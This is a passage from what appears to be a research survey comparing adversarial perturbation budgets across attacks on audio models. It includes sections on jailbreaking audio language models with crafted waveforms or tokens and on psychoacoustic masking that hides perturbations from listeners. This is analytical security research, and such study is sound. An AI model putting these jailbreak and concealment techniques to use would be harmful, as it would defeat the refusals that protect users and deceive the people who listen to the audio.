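| small | 2.0% | 52.0% | 61.5% | 75.4% | 77.4% | 89.8% |
| medium | 1.5% | 36.5% | 38.9% | 49.5% | 49.3% | 63.3% |
| large | 1.6% | 32.6% | 34.1% | 45.3% | 38.8% | 49.2% |

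A larger budget raised the error rate in every row, and also for the four English-only models and a SpeechBrain recogniser. Going from 40 to 35 dB added 7 to 14 points. On the multilingual models, the attack at 40 dB raised the error rate slightly more than random noise with 10,000 times its energy. That 40 dB difference in energy is close to the 45 dB that the linear model gives for a two-second clip.

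The results for the two kinds of budget are less consistent with each other. Olivier and Raj give an average signal-to-noise ratio of 49 dB at ε = 0.0015. A perturbation that quiet also satisfies the 40 dB budget, so the best 40 dB attack should do at least as much damage, but theirs did less on all ten models. The L2 search may have been weak, or the L∞ perturbations may have been louder than stated. If the L∞ perturbations changed every sample by the full ε, speech at a level of 0.05 would give ratios of about 30 dB at ε = 0.0015 and 20 dB at ε = 0.005. Error rates on the tiny, base and small models in the table would then rise with perturbation energy across all four columns. On medium and large, however, the 35 dB attack would still have done more damage than the louder one at ε = 0.0015.

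*Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) plots word error rate against signal-to-perturbation ratio for many recognisers, with the search fixed at 100 rounds for every budget. This isolates the effect of the budget, but it may weaken the attack at large budgets, which tend to need more rounds.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newer sweeps cover more kinds of model. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) tested bird-call classifiers at five budgets. The attacks had almost no effect at ε = 0.001, but severely degraded every classifier at ε = 0.2. When attacks at ε = 0.2 targeted the networks' internal features, a model trained to resist attacks scored highest, at 0.13, where 1 means no damage. The networks take spectrograms as input, which show how the frequencies in a sound change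 over time, so these ε values are not necessarily equivalent to limits on audio samples.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) tested ε = 0.001, 0.002, 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 to choose settings for its baseline attacks on speech recognisers. It chose the value that gave the highest error rate while three automatic ratings of speech quality stayed above 2.5. For both baseline methods this was 0.02, the largest value tested, so the sweep does not show whether a larger budget would have raised the error rate further.

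Torp and colleagues ran the widest recent sweep, testing seven budgets from 0.00001 to 0.01 against CLAP. They computed the perturbations on public CLAP models and tested them on five copies of one of those models, each trained for 20 more passes over a captioning dataset. They tried to make the models assign a chosen label to clips from ESC-50, a dataset of 50 kinds of everyday sound. Larger budgets consistently gave higher success, and the extra training lowered it only slightly. The smallest budget is about a third of a 16-bit step, which is too small to survive in an ordinary audio file.

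Torp and colleagues used ε = 0.0025 for their main experiments and also measured loudness at 0.001. Raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.0025 could make a perturbation up to 8 dB louder. The measured ratio fell by about 7 dB, from 38.5 to 31.6 dB on ESC-50 and from 35.2 to 28.1 dB on UrbanSound8K, a set of city noises in ten classes. The perturbations grew by slightly less than the higher limit allowed, so many samples reached the limit but others did not.

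In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested five minimum signal-to-noise ratios (17, 22, 27, 32 and 37 dB) on Polish speech with Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. They converted each ratio into a per-sample limit, ε, by assuming that every sample changes by the full ε. For speech at a level of 0.05, ε runs from 0.007 down to 0.0007. The attacker has the public version of a recogniser and tries to disrupt a private version that someone has fine-tuned on their own data. The researchers used the sweep mainly to test a defence, and they report that the defence holds up over the whole range.

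The clearest exception to success rising with budget comes from Hussain and colleagues, who computed one shared soundtrack perturbation for many video clips. It turned 49.2 per cent of correct answers into wrong ones at ε = 0.3 and 73.5 per cent at ε = 1.0, but the perturbations found at 0.7 were weaker. Like any such fall, this points to a weaker search rather than a more robust model. The search also mattered on one multiple-choice benchmark, where success ranged from 10 to 96 per cent depending only on which loss the attacker minimised. Longer optimisation helped more than extra training data. Whisper's errors, by contrast, depended mainly on how loud the perturbation was.

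### Single-recording, universal and transfer attacks

Single-recording and universal attacks on Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech can be compared fairly directly, because Carlini and Wagner and Neekhara and colleagues used speech from the same collection and measured loudness the same way. Carlini and Wagner fitted a perturbation to each recording and obtained the exact phrase they wanted every time, at an average peak of -31 dB. Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation, at -32 dB, garbled the transcripts of 89 per cent of recordings but gave no control over what the transcripts said. Fitting the perturbation to the recording therefore achieves a much harder goal at about the same loudness.

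How much an attacker loses by using a universal perturbation depends on the goal. Olivier and Raj tried to make Whisper mistake one language for another, which ruins the transcript. At 45 dB, perturbations made for each recording raised the word error rate above 100 per cent for Armenian and Lithuanian. Their universal perturbation, at 40 dB, had about three times the energy and added 20 to 40 percentage points to the error rate in every language. It was weaker overall, but the attacker could compute it once from 70 sentences and reuse it.

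A perturbation made for one recording rarely works on others. Lu and colleagues computed five perturbations, each from a single recording, for LAS, their most vulnerable recogniser, and tested them on the other recordings. Average success was 0.7 per cent on one test set and 2.7 per cent on the other, against more than 99 per cent for a perturbation trained on the full collection. Attacks on live speech fall between these two cases. Xie and colleagues generate a new perturbation from the words spoken so far, but at 20 dB, which gives it 100 times the relative energy of Olivier and Raj's 40 dB attacks.

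Attacks also need larger perturbations when they lack access to the model's gradients. Olivier and Raj's white-box attack at ε = 0.0015 gave the SpeechBrain recogniser a word error rate of 82 per cent. Biolková and Nguyen attacked a SpeechBrain recogniser trained on the same speech using only its transcripts, and needed an average perturbation of 0.028 to change the transcript at all, which is about 19 times the amplitude for a much easier goal.

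Transfer attacks avoid queries, but their success depends on how closely the source and target models are related. The next table gives results from Torp and colleagues at ε = 0.0025. "Changed" is the share of correctly labelled clips that received a wrong label after the attack, and "chosen" is the share of all clips that received the label the attacker wanted.

| Model tested | Relation to the attacked models | Changed, ESC-50 | Chosen, ESC-50 | Changed, UrbanSound8K | Chosen, UrbanSound8K |
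|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four public CLAP models | the attacked models themselves | 96–98% | 82–91% | 83–87% | 78–84% |
| Audio Flamingo 1 | contains one of them, unaltered | 71.2% | 26.5% | 54.9% | 28.8% |
| Pengi | started from CLAP, then fine-tuned | 49.8% | 14.3% | 50.5% | 19.9% |
| Audio Flamingo 2 | separately trained CLAP-style encoder | 18.3% | 3.3% | 19.1% | 13.1% |

At a fixed budget, the success rate for a chosen label falls from over 80 per cent to 3 per cent as the relationship grows more distant. Even the 13.1 per cent in the last row overstates the attacker's control, because Audio Flamingo 2 mislabels 60 per cent of the unaltered UrbanSound8K clips. If those errors were spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, a randomly chosen target would come up about 7 per cent of the time without any attack.

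Nafez and colleagues found that attacks transferred much better from a public recogniser to models fine-tuned from it. At 27 dB, the attacks produced an average word error rate of about 136 per cent on the public models and 92.6 per cent on the fine-tuned ones, whose error rate on clean speech was 16.4 per cent. Attackers without access to such a closely related model have generally used louder perturbations. *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) reports ratios mostly in the 20s of decibels for transfer attacks on Whisper, whereas white-box attacks on it work at 35 to 45 dB.

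An attacker's knowledge of the target model can matter as much as the loudness of the perturbation. Nafez and colleagues attacked their defended Polish version of Whisper in three ways, all at 27 dB. The word error rate was 12.0 per cent on clean speech and 24.2 per cent with perturbations computed on the public model. It rose to 44.1 per cent when the attacker copied the defence and trained a stand-in model on other data, and to 57.5 per cent when the attacker had the defended model's gradients.

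## Budget sweeps on audio language models

Jailbreaks on audio language models rarely show the rise in success with budget that is typical of attacks on recognisers and classifiers. Four studies report jailbreak success at more than one budget. Two found no clear trend. In the third, success at two budgets fell by about half or more when the researchers reran the attacks. In the fourth, success rose steadily with the budget. Each sweep used a single model, usually with 60 or fewer test requests per budget.

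The perturbation's task also differs between studies. Gupta and colleagues gave the model the harmful request as text, along with the altered recording. In Peri and colleagues' attack, the recording is a person speaking the request, so the perturbation only has to stop the model from refusing. In *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*, the recording is a harmless question about the weather and the input doesn't contain the harmful request, so the perturbation alone has to elicit the harmful answer.

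### Budgets of 0.1 and below

Gupta and colleagues ran the widest sweep, with perturbation limits of ε = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. They started from five recordings that come with SALMONN. "Mountain" is two seconds of a boy asking which mountain is the highest in the world, and "Music" is 19 seconds of a song. "Duck", "Gunshots" and "Excitement" are one- to ten-second clips of men talking.

To test the altered recordings, the researchers collected 140 harmful prompts that SALMONN normally declines to answer, 20 in each of seven categories. Most experiments used only the 60 prompts in the three categories about hatred and insults, which resemble the sentences the attack optimises for. The language model Mixtral 8x7B labelled each answer as toxic or refused, and the researchers also checked answers by hand.

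Success averaged 17.7 per cent across the ε limits. Gupta and colleagues report that the strictness of a limit did not correlate with the success rate, and that the strictest limit produced the most potent attack. They report the same for their limits on the length of a snippet played before the recording.

Attacks under an ε limit succeeded on only 17.7 per cent of prompts on average, so their success rate could not fall far as the budget tightened. Random noise drew toxic answers to 8 per cent of the prompts, which means the typical attack added only about ten points. Some runs may have stayed near 8 per cent at every budget. A flat curve in those runs would mean that the attack was weak throughout, and would be little evidence of whether a strong attack still works under a tight limit.

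The average also hides large differences between recordings. A table of how well the jailbreaks withstood filtering and re-recording gives starting success rates for Mountain and Music, both at ε = 0.001 and with no stated limit. Mountain succeeded on 34 of 60 prompts (56.7 per cent) at ε = 0.001 and 20 (33.3 per cent) with no stated limit. Music did better with no stated limit, succeeding on 24 prompts (40.0 per cent) compared with 16 (26.7 per cent) at ε = 0.001. Averaged over both recordings, the attack at ε = 0.001 succeeded on three more prompts than the one with no stated limit.

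The Music results fit the argument from nested budgets, in which a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. The Mountain results do not fit it if the row with no stated limit really had no limit, because that search could have returned the perturbation that worked on 34 prompts but returned one that worked on 20.

The recordings differed in training rounds as well as content. Gupta and colleagues searched for the number of rounds that worked best on each recording and then kept it fixed, using 500 for Mountain, 1,000 for Music and Duck, and 100 for the other two. Mountain and Duck consistently gave higher success rates. In general, recordings whose loss was already low before the attack did better under the limits, and the researchers suggest this was probably because they needed a smaller change. Length and content had no obvious effect.

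It is unclear which limit produced the strongest attack. The paper's text calls the strictest limit, 0.0001, the "most potent" and gives 55 per cent as the highest success rate for an imperceptible perturbation. But the table lists 56.7 per cent for Mountain at ε = 0.001, which the paper also counts as inaudible, and another passage gives a range of 7 to 40 per cent for the stealthy jailbreaks. Since 55 and 56.7 per cent are 33 and 34 prompts out of 60, the table may come from a second test of the same attack in which one more answer counted as toxic. "Most potent" could also refer to an average over the five recordings. Either way, success shows no trend over a thousandfold range of limits.

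Peri and colleagues had far more success with perturbations in the same size range. They attacked four of their own models, each combining a speech encoder with a language model, either Flan-T5 or Mistral. The test set contained 180 harmful questions read aloud, each at two sampling rates. Success rates ranged from 93.4 per cent, at an average signal-to-perturbation ratio of 62 dB, to 97.0 per cent, at 68 dB. Random noise at 30 or 60 dB succeeded at most 7.3 per cent of the time, even with three tries per recording.

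The search had no perturbation limit, but it used a fixed step of 0.00001 per round, so no sample could move by more than 0.0002 in 20 rounds. On the Mistral-based models, 80 per cent of the successful attacks needed fewer than 20 rounds. A limit of 0.0002 would have left those attacks unchanged, and the success rate would have been at least 77 per cent. The Flan-T5 models needed up to 40 rounds to reach the same share of successful attacks, so the equivalent limit is 0.0004.

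Success in this experiment therefore depends on the budget, but mostly at limits below those anyone has swept. Raising the limit on the Mistral models above 0.0002 could have raised success by at most 20 points. For speech with a root-mean-square level of 0.05, a ratio of 68 dB means a typical change of 0.00002 per sample. That is about two-thirds of one 16-bit step, so saving the audio as an ordinary file might disrupt the attack.

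The gap between roughly 95 per cent and 17.7 per cent probably comes more from the task than from the budget. Peri and colleagues fitted each perturbation to one spoken question, whereas Gupta and colleagues needed one altered recording to work with 60 prompts not used in the optimisation. When Peri and colleagues reused perturbations from other questions, success fell to between 5.1 and 8.2 per cent, even though they tried ten perturbations on each recording. Their models also differ from SALMONN, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the gap comes from reuse.

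### Budgets above 0.1

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* tests ε = 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, starting at the top of Gupta and colleagues' range. These limits are loose enough to allow perturbations louder than the speech. The paper's attack, WhisperInject, is designed to keep the spoken words recognisable but not to be inaudible.

WhisperInject first looks for a harmful answer that the target model can be made to produce. It then alters the weather recording until the model gives a similar answer. The model in the sweep was Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small open model that accepts text, images, audio and video. The test requests were 23 prompts from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

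Two judges scored the answers. StrongREJECT uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to rate whether an answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. LlamaGuard, a classifier from Meta, labels answers safe or unsafe. The last column gives an automatic estimate of how intelligible the speech remains, where higher is clearer.

| ε | Success by StrongREJECT | Success by LlamaGuard | Intelligibility |
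|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.0% (20 of 23) | 91.3% (21 of 23) | 0.696 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% (15 of 23) | 82.6% (19 of 23) | 0.648 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% (19 of 23) | 91.3% (21 of 23) | 0.591 |

Success was lowest at the middle budget according to both judges, but as the budget rose from 0.2 to 0.3, the number of successful prompts fell by only five according to one judge and two according to the other. The paper warns against assuming that larger budgets systematically produce stronger attacks, and adds that the course of the optimisation and differences between judges can also affect the measured rate. The results are also not evidence that smaller budgets produce stronger attacks.

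Intelligibility fell with each increase in the budget, which suggests that the limit had been constraining the attack and that the attack used at least part of the increase. It did not need to use the increase to become more reliable, however, because the search stops once a judge model rates the answer at least 8 out of 10 for harmfulness and the answer is close enough to the planned one. Runs that miss this standard get up to three retries. If an attack meets the same standard at every budget, its success will tend to be similar across budgets.

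Other choices in the same study made at least as much difference as the limit. All of the following results are for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B at ε = 0.2, scored by StrongREJECT:

- With an ordinary answer from the target model as the goal, instead of a harmful one found by the search, success was 17.4 per cent. With a harmful answer written by a different model, it was 65.2 per cent.
- On the 100 prompts of JailbreakBench, another public collection, success was 61.0 per cent.
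- With three different harmless phrases as the base recording, success ranged from 73.9 to 87.0 per cent.

Changing the prompt collection thus moved the result by 26 points, slightly more than the largest difference between budgets.

A similar dip appeared at ε = 0.7 in the sweep by Hussain and colleagues, even though they trained each attack until it stopped improving.

### Success that fell on a second run

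An attack that works once may not work again, contrary to the assumption behind all these figures. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) found this in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, which studied AdvWave-P, an attack that adds a perturbation to a spoken harmful request, on the open model Qwen2-Audio. They wanted to learn which frequencies in the perturbation matter, so they needed attacks that behaved the same way every time.

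One study converted 520 AdvBench prompts to synthetic speech and optimised each perturbation for 3,000 rounds with a budget of ε = 0.01. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, classified 0.8 per cent of the answers as jailbroken before the attack and 76.7 per cent after it. A check against human labels suggests that the true rate after the attack is about 87 per cent.

They also optimised attacks at half and at twice that limit, and tested them on 50 prompts. When they loaded the model afresh and ran the finished audio again, most of the success disappeared at the lower limit and nearly half of it at the higher:

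| ε | Success during optimisation | Success when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 84% (42 of 50) | 32% (16 of 50) |
| 0.02 | 76% (38 of 50) | 40% (20 of 50) |

Chen and colleagues have not found the cause. They used the same clean audio for optimisation and later tests, which removes one possible mismatch. They dropped both budgets and based all their results on ε = 0.01.

The two columns support opposite conclusions about the effect of the budget. The tighter limit succeeded on four more prompts than the looser one during optimisation, but on four fewer in the rerun. Adding the main result gives success rates of 32, 77 and 40 per cent at ε = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. Every perturbation allowed at 0.01 is also allowed at 0.02, so the drop from 77 to 40 per cent must come from the search, from whatever went wrong between the two runs, or from the smaller set of prompts, rather than from the model.

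Lasting attacks on Qwen2-Audio are also possible at ε = 0.02. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025) used that limit for a universal perturbation designed to make the model transcribe any recording as a chosen command. They optimised it on one collection of speech for 30,000 rounds and tested it on others, usually with 1,000 recordings from each. Average success for the three commands ranged from 72.8 to 92.6 per cent, counting only exact matches. This goal differs from a jailbreak, but the perturbations worked on recordings that were not used to optimise them.

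Even at ε = 0.01, the success rate varied from run to run. The main tests used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. When Chen and colleagues instead had the model choose tokens at random in proportion to their probability, success on the same 520 prompts ranged from 56 to 75 per cent over three runs. That range is wider than they would expect from chance in a sample of that size, and they could not explain it. The audio did not change between runs, yet the 19-point difference is nearly as large as the biggest difference between budgets in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial*.

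Modest changes in loudness mattered less. Chen and colleagues scaled finished perturbations down by 4 to 13 per cent, and success stayed between 75 and 79 per cent according to a different judge model. Unlike a sweep, this test does not let the attacker search again at the lower level. It shows that the attacks did not need their full amplitude to work.

It is hard to say how much rerunning the finished audio would change the other studies' results. Peri and colleagues stopped each search at the first answer that was both unsafe and relevant, so an answer that appeared by luck would have counted as a success. Their paper's table on defences gives success rates of 90.3 to 93.9 per cent for the same four models with no defence. If those figures come from a new run of the finished audio, the success rate fell by only three or four percentage points.

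### A budget on rebuilt audio

The sweep in which success rises with the budget uses a different kind of limit and a different kind of model, SpeechGPT. A component called HuBERT converts the recording into speech tokens from a fixed set, and SpeechGPT's language model receives only those tokens, not a continuous description of the sound.

In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore attacked the tokens first. They took the tokens of a spoken harmful request and searched for extra ones that would make the model comply when appended. This search involves no waveform and no noise budget. They then generated audio from the resulting sequence with a vocoder, which turns speech tokens back into sound, and adjusted added noise until HuBERT converted the audio into that same sequence.

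The noise budget limits only that last adjustment, which starts from a synthetic waveform that already contains the extra tokens. Even with a budget of zero, that waveform might still work if HuBERT encoded it as the intended tokens. In the studies above, ε covers everything the attacker does to the recording, so a budget of zero gives back the original.

Ma and colleagues measured the mismatch between the planned tokens and the ones HuBERT returned, which they call the reverse loss. It dropped sharply once the budget passed 0.04. Attack success rose with the budget and exceeded 93 per cent at 0.1. A version of the attack built entirely from optimised tokens, with no spoken request, also succeeded more often as the budget rose, but it did worse at every budget.

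The rise is expected from this design because the search has already found the jailbreak tokens, and the noise budget determines how accurately the audio can reproduce them. With too little noise, HuBERT outputs some wrong tokens and the model receives a corrupted version of the attack. Ma and colleagues suggest that a larger budget also lets the model give the jailbreak answer with more confidence.

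The test set was again small, with ten questions in each of six categories, and the researchers judged the answers mainly by hand. In their main comparison, the attack succeeded 89 per cent of the time on average, against 23 per cent for the plain spoken requests. The success rate in one category was 95 per cent, which is possible with ten questions only if the researchers tried some of them more than once.

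*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) limits changes to the waveform even less directly. It applies L∞ limits of ε = 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 to changes in the internal values of EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio. The model under attack still receives an ordinary 16-bit file. A limit of 0.5 on those values has no fixed equivalent in changes to audio samples, and the paper recommends comparing the resulting sound quality instead. Its attacks also have other goals, such as getting a model to recommend an underqualified job candidate.

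### The jailbreak studies compared

The table sets out the jailbreak results. "Requests" gives the number of test prompts or recordings behind each success rate.

| Study | Model | Attack | Limit | Requests | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | SALMONN-7B | White-box; one altered recording beside many typed requests | ε = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 | 60 | Mixtral 8x7B, with checks by hand | 17.7% on average, no correlation with ε |
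| Peri and colleagues | Four models of their own | White-box; fitted to each spoken request | None, but changes cannot exceed 0.001 | Up to 360 | Claude 2.1 | 93.4–97.0% at 62–68 dB |
| Chen and colleagues, main test | Qwen2-Audio | White-box; fitted to each spoken request | ε = 0.01 | 520 | GPT-4o-mini | 76.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, other limits | Qwen2-Audio | Same attack | ε = 0.005, 0.02 | 50 | Not specified | 84% and 76%, then 32% and 40% when rerun |
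| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | White-box; harmless recording, fitted to each request | ε = 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 23 | StrongREJECT; LlamaGuard | 87.0%, 65.2%, 82.6%; 91.3%, 82.6%, 91.3% |
| Ma and colleagues | SpeechGPT | Token search, then rebuilt audio | Noise budgets including 0.1 | 60 | Mainly people | Rises with the budget, over 93% at 0.1 |

The model, task and judge change from row to row in the table, so the fact that the quietest perturbations have the highest success rates is not evidence that quieter attacks work better. Peri and colleagues' perturbations only had to overturn a refusal, and changes of 0.0002 were often enough. WhisperInject has to make the model respond to a question about the weather with a harmful answer, and its smallest tested limit was a thousand times larger.

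Results on Qwen2-Audio come closest to a single-model comparison. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* also tested WhisperInject on this model and reports 88.0 per cent success on AdvBench prompts, as judged by a language model. AdvWave-P achieved 76.7 per cent at ε = 0.01 with a similar judge. WhisperInject's default limit is 20 times as large, but its task is harder, so the 11-point difference cannot be attributed to the budget.

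The sweeps also differ in how well they could have shown a trend. WhisperInject's three budgets span a factor of 2.5, or 8 dB. Many curves for speech recognisers would look flat over so short a range, particularly with success already near 90 per cent. Chen and colleagues' budgets span 12 dB, but the rerun makes two of the three unusable.

Gupta and colleagues' sweep provides the most information about the absence of a trend because it spans 60 dB, a thousandfold range of perturbation limits. The success rate of Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbations for DeepSpeech rose by 32 points over a fourfold increase in the limit. An effect of that size on SALMONN should have been visible in Gupta and colleagues' sweep, unless the attack was too weak at every limit. The 56.7 per cent success rate for the Mountain recording at ε = 0.001 is evidence against that explanation for at least that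 recording.

None of the waveform sweeps includes a budget below 0.0001. The first ten steps of Peri and colleagues' search were below that value, and their results imply that this is where a limit would begin to stop a large share of the attacks.

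## Other kinds of limit and what listeners hear

Researchers limit perturbations mainly so that people will not notice them, but ε measures numerical changes to the audio without accounting for hearing. Some studies therefore limit what a listener could hear, which frequencies the attacker may use, or how long the added sound may last. If attack success depended on one of these quantities, a flat curve of success against ε would be less surprising. The results also help test whether a stricter limit weakens an attack.

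### Why ε is a poor guide to audibility

A perturbation that changes every sample by 0.001 is 40 dB quieter than music with a root-mean-square level of 0.1. In a pause where the only other sound is background noise at a level of 0.0005, the same perturbation is 6 dB louder than the noise. Pauses matter in practice because Carlini and Wagner's limit on the largest change leads to a little perturbation throughout the recording, as Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) note in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. People also hear a faint sound at 3,000 Hz far more easily than one of equal energy at 50 Hz.

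Requiring a minimum signal-to-perturbation ratio solves part of the problem. Xie and colleagues prefer this limit because the ear responds more to energy than to the size of single samples. But they compute the ratio over a three-second window, so a perturbation can meet their 20 dB requirement on average and still stand out in a pause. Their attack also covers speech not yet spoken. They scaled their perturbations using the true energy of that speech, which a live attacker could only estimate. Estimating it from the preceding speech would shift the ratio by a median of 1.3 dB, and by at least 3.4 dB in a tenth of cases.

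No fixed formula converts one kind of limit into another. In Xie and colleagues' work, the average largest change to a sample varied by almost a factor of two at 20 dB. In Torp and colleagues' work, perturbations with the same ε had about twice as much energy relative to the recordings on one dataset as on another.

Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, compared norms with a limit based on hearing. They attacked denoisers, which remove background noise from speech, and tried to turn the output into gibberish. On a single recording, they adjusted the limits until the attacks did roughly equal damage, then listened to the results themselves. The perturbations limited by a norm were easier to hear, because they put energy at frequencies and moments where the ear is sensitive.

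### Hiding a perturbation under louder sounds

A loud sound can make quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, an effect called masking. MP3 compression relies on it to discard sounds that listeners would not miss. Schönherr and colleagues used masking in 2018 to hide attacks on Kaldi, a speech recogniser that combines a neural network with older statistical methods. Qin and colleagues applied it to Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely from neural networks. Their procedure estimates how loud a perturbation can be at each moment and frequency before a person hears it:

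1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples, or about an eighth of a second, and compute the power at each frequency.
2. Find the maskers, which are the peaks loud enough to hear in silence and stronger than anything close to them in frequency.
3. Estimate how much each masker hides around it, and combine these estimates with the quietest level that people can hear in silence. The result is a threshold θ(k) for each frequency k in each window.
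4. Add a penalty to the attack's loss wherever the perturbation exceeds the threshold.

With p(k) for the perturbation's power in decibels and L for the attack's usual loss, the attacker minimises

L + α · average over k of max(p(k) − θ(k), 0)

where α sets how much audibility counts. The search starts with an ordinary attack under a shrinking ε, then drops ε altogether and relies on the penalty. Every 20 rounds it raises α if the attack still works, and every 50 rounds it lowers α if the attack has failed.

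All 1,000 attacks made Lingvo output the chosen sentence exactly. This success rate is weak evidence of how strict the limit was, because the search makes the perturbation quieter only while the attack keeps working. As in Carlini and Wagner's search for the smallest perturbation, the informative result is how audible the final perturbations were.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed simple checks, and gave each participant one of three tasks. For comparison, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack, aimed at the same sentences.

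| Task | Unaltered audio | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Attack with masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen to one clip and report any noise | 19% heard noise | 66% | 23% |
| Compare an attacked clip with the original and pick the more natural | (guessing gives 50%) | 82% picked the original | 66% |
| Compare two clips and say whether they are identical | 85% said identical | 24% | 76% |

Whether the masked attack is imperceptible depends on the listening task. People who heard a single attacked clip reported noise about as often as they did for clean speech. When they could compare the clip with the original, they told the two apart noticeably better than chance. The single-clip task is closer to most real attacks, in which the listener never hears the original.

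Qin and colleagues repeated the listening tasks with attacks built to survive simulated room echo, which need a larger perturbation. Even with masking, 83 per cent of listeners heard noise in these clips, compared with 6 per cent for clean speech. In the earlier test, 19 per cent had heard noise in clean speech. Qin and colleagues think hearing obviously noisy clips made the clean ones easier to recognise. Percentages from different listening tests are therefore hard to compare, even when the question is the same.

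Calculating a masking threshold also requires an assumed playback volume, because the quietest audible level is fixed in absolute terms. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component of each recording to 96 dB. A perturbation that is inaudible only because it is faint could become audible if the listener turns up the volume.

### A masking limit that did change success

Schwarzer and colleagues turned the masking threshold into a true budget. After each step of the search, they scaled down any part of the perturbation that exceeded the threshold at its moment and frequency:

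new size = old size × min(1, 10^((θ − p)/20))

They also accounted for masking over time, in which a sound can hide fainter ones for up to 100 milliseconds after it and up to 20 milliseconds before it. They lowered all thresholds by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted amplitude to a quarter, because listeners in earlier studies had still detected attacks at the standard thresholds.

Schwarzer and colleagues measured damage with STOI (short-time objective intelligibility), an automatic score that compares speech with a clean reference and runs from -1 to 1. In one test with moderate noise and echo, after 5,000 rounds of attack, the output of three denoisers scored 1.0 to 1.3 points lower than the input. The fourth, Full-SubNet+, lost only 0.34 points. Its gradients grew so large, with norms of 10³⁰ or more, that the attack's search became unstable. They attribute the model's resistance to this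 numerical problem.

They then varied the strictness, lowering the thresholds by 8, 12 or 16 dB. The strictest setting also shortened the time for which a sound could mask later ones. Averaged over recording conditions, strictness significantly affected the damage, although the attacks remained effective at every setting. The effect was largest in recordings with little noise and no echo, where there was less sound to mask a perturbation. From loosest to strictest, the settings differ by a factor of only 2.5 in amplitude, the same range as the three budgets in the WhisperInject sweep, which showed no trend. A graded score such as STOI may help to detect an effect over this range, because it registers a slight weakening that a yes-or-no count of jailbreaks could miss.

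The strictness of the limit mattered less when Schwarzer and colleagues simulated playing the audio in a room. Loosening it from 12 to 8 dB below the standard thresholds did little extra damage. They are not certain why, but suggest that their search for this setting may be responsible, or that room echo smooths the perturbations away. These attacks also ended with limits about 6 dB looser than the direct ones, so they may already have been doing nearly as much damage as they could.

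Fifteen audio and multimedia researchers took part in the listening test, which used the strictest limit. They tried to identify the attacked clip in each of 12 pairs and were right 59 per cent of the time. Schwarzer and colleagues used a statistical test that allows for differences between listeners and between clips, and could not distinguish this result from guessing. They concede that a less conservative test might have found a difference. All the clips had echo, which makes a perturbation easier to hide, so the result may not apply to recordings without it.

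The loosest limit produced audible crackling in a sample without echo, and the crackling disappeared as the researchers tightened the limit. Yet on most of their automatic quality measures, the attacked recordings' scores did not differ significantly between the three limits, so such measures can evidently miss a fault that a person notices.

Masking is especially restrictive for universal perturbations, which have to stay below the masking threshold of every recording. Schwarzer and colleagues kept the background noise and the room the same for all recordings to make this as easy as possible, but their universal perturbations still only slightly reduced the quality of the output.

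### Limits on frequency and duration

Gupta and colleagues also tried to hide their jailbreaks of SALMONN either by restricting the attack to certain frequencies or by putting all of it in a short snippet played before the recording. Average success was 14 per cent with the frequency limits and 15.4 per cent with the snippets, compared with 17.7 per cent under the ε limits. On 60 prompts, these averages mean between eight and eleven successes, while random noise alone gives about five.

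The frequency limits were meant to place information outside the range of human hearing, which is roughly 20 to 20,000 Hz. A filter deletes everything between a lower and an upper cut-off and keeps the rest. But audio with 16,000 samples per second contains nothing above 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate. All four upper cut-offs are at or above that point, so only sound below the lower cut-off remains. The last column gives the number of independent values the attacker can still choose in a two-second recording, which is about twice the bandwidth times the duration.

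| Frequencies deleted | What remains | Share of the available range | Free values in two seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–8,000 Hz | Below 1,000 Hz | 12.5% | 4,000 |
| 100–10,000 Hz | Below 100 Hz | 1.25% | 400 |
| 50–15,000 Hz | Below 50 Hz | 0.6% | 200 |
| 40–20,000 Hz | Below 40 Hz | 0.5% | 160 |

The filter alone does not make a perturbation inaudible. People hear sounds below 1,000 Hz well, and much of the energy in speech lies there. The ear is far less sensitive between 20 and 40 Hz, but the filter does not limit loudness, and a loud enough rumble is still audible.

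It is also unclear whether Gupta and colleagues filtered the whole audio or only the perturbation, though it was probably only the perturbation. Their formula applies the filter to the whole audio, which at the tightest setting would delete the speech and leave only a low rumble. But they report that SALMONN's speech component still transcribed the stealthy jailbreaks correctly, which would hardly be possible if the words were gone.

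One result raises doubts even about that reading. With the tightest frequency limit, the jailbreak based on the Mountain recording succeeded on 22 of 60 prompts. It still succeeded on 17 after the researchers passed the finished audio through a different filter, which keeps only a middle range of frequencies. If this filter removed everything below 40 Hz, it should have removed the entire perturbation. The paper does not give the filter's cut-offs, so it may have let some of the lowest frequencies through. If it did not, either the perturbation was not confined to those frequencies or the Mountain recording draws toxic answers without much help from the perturbation.

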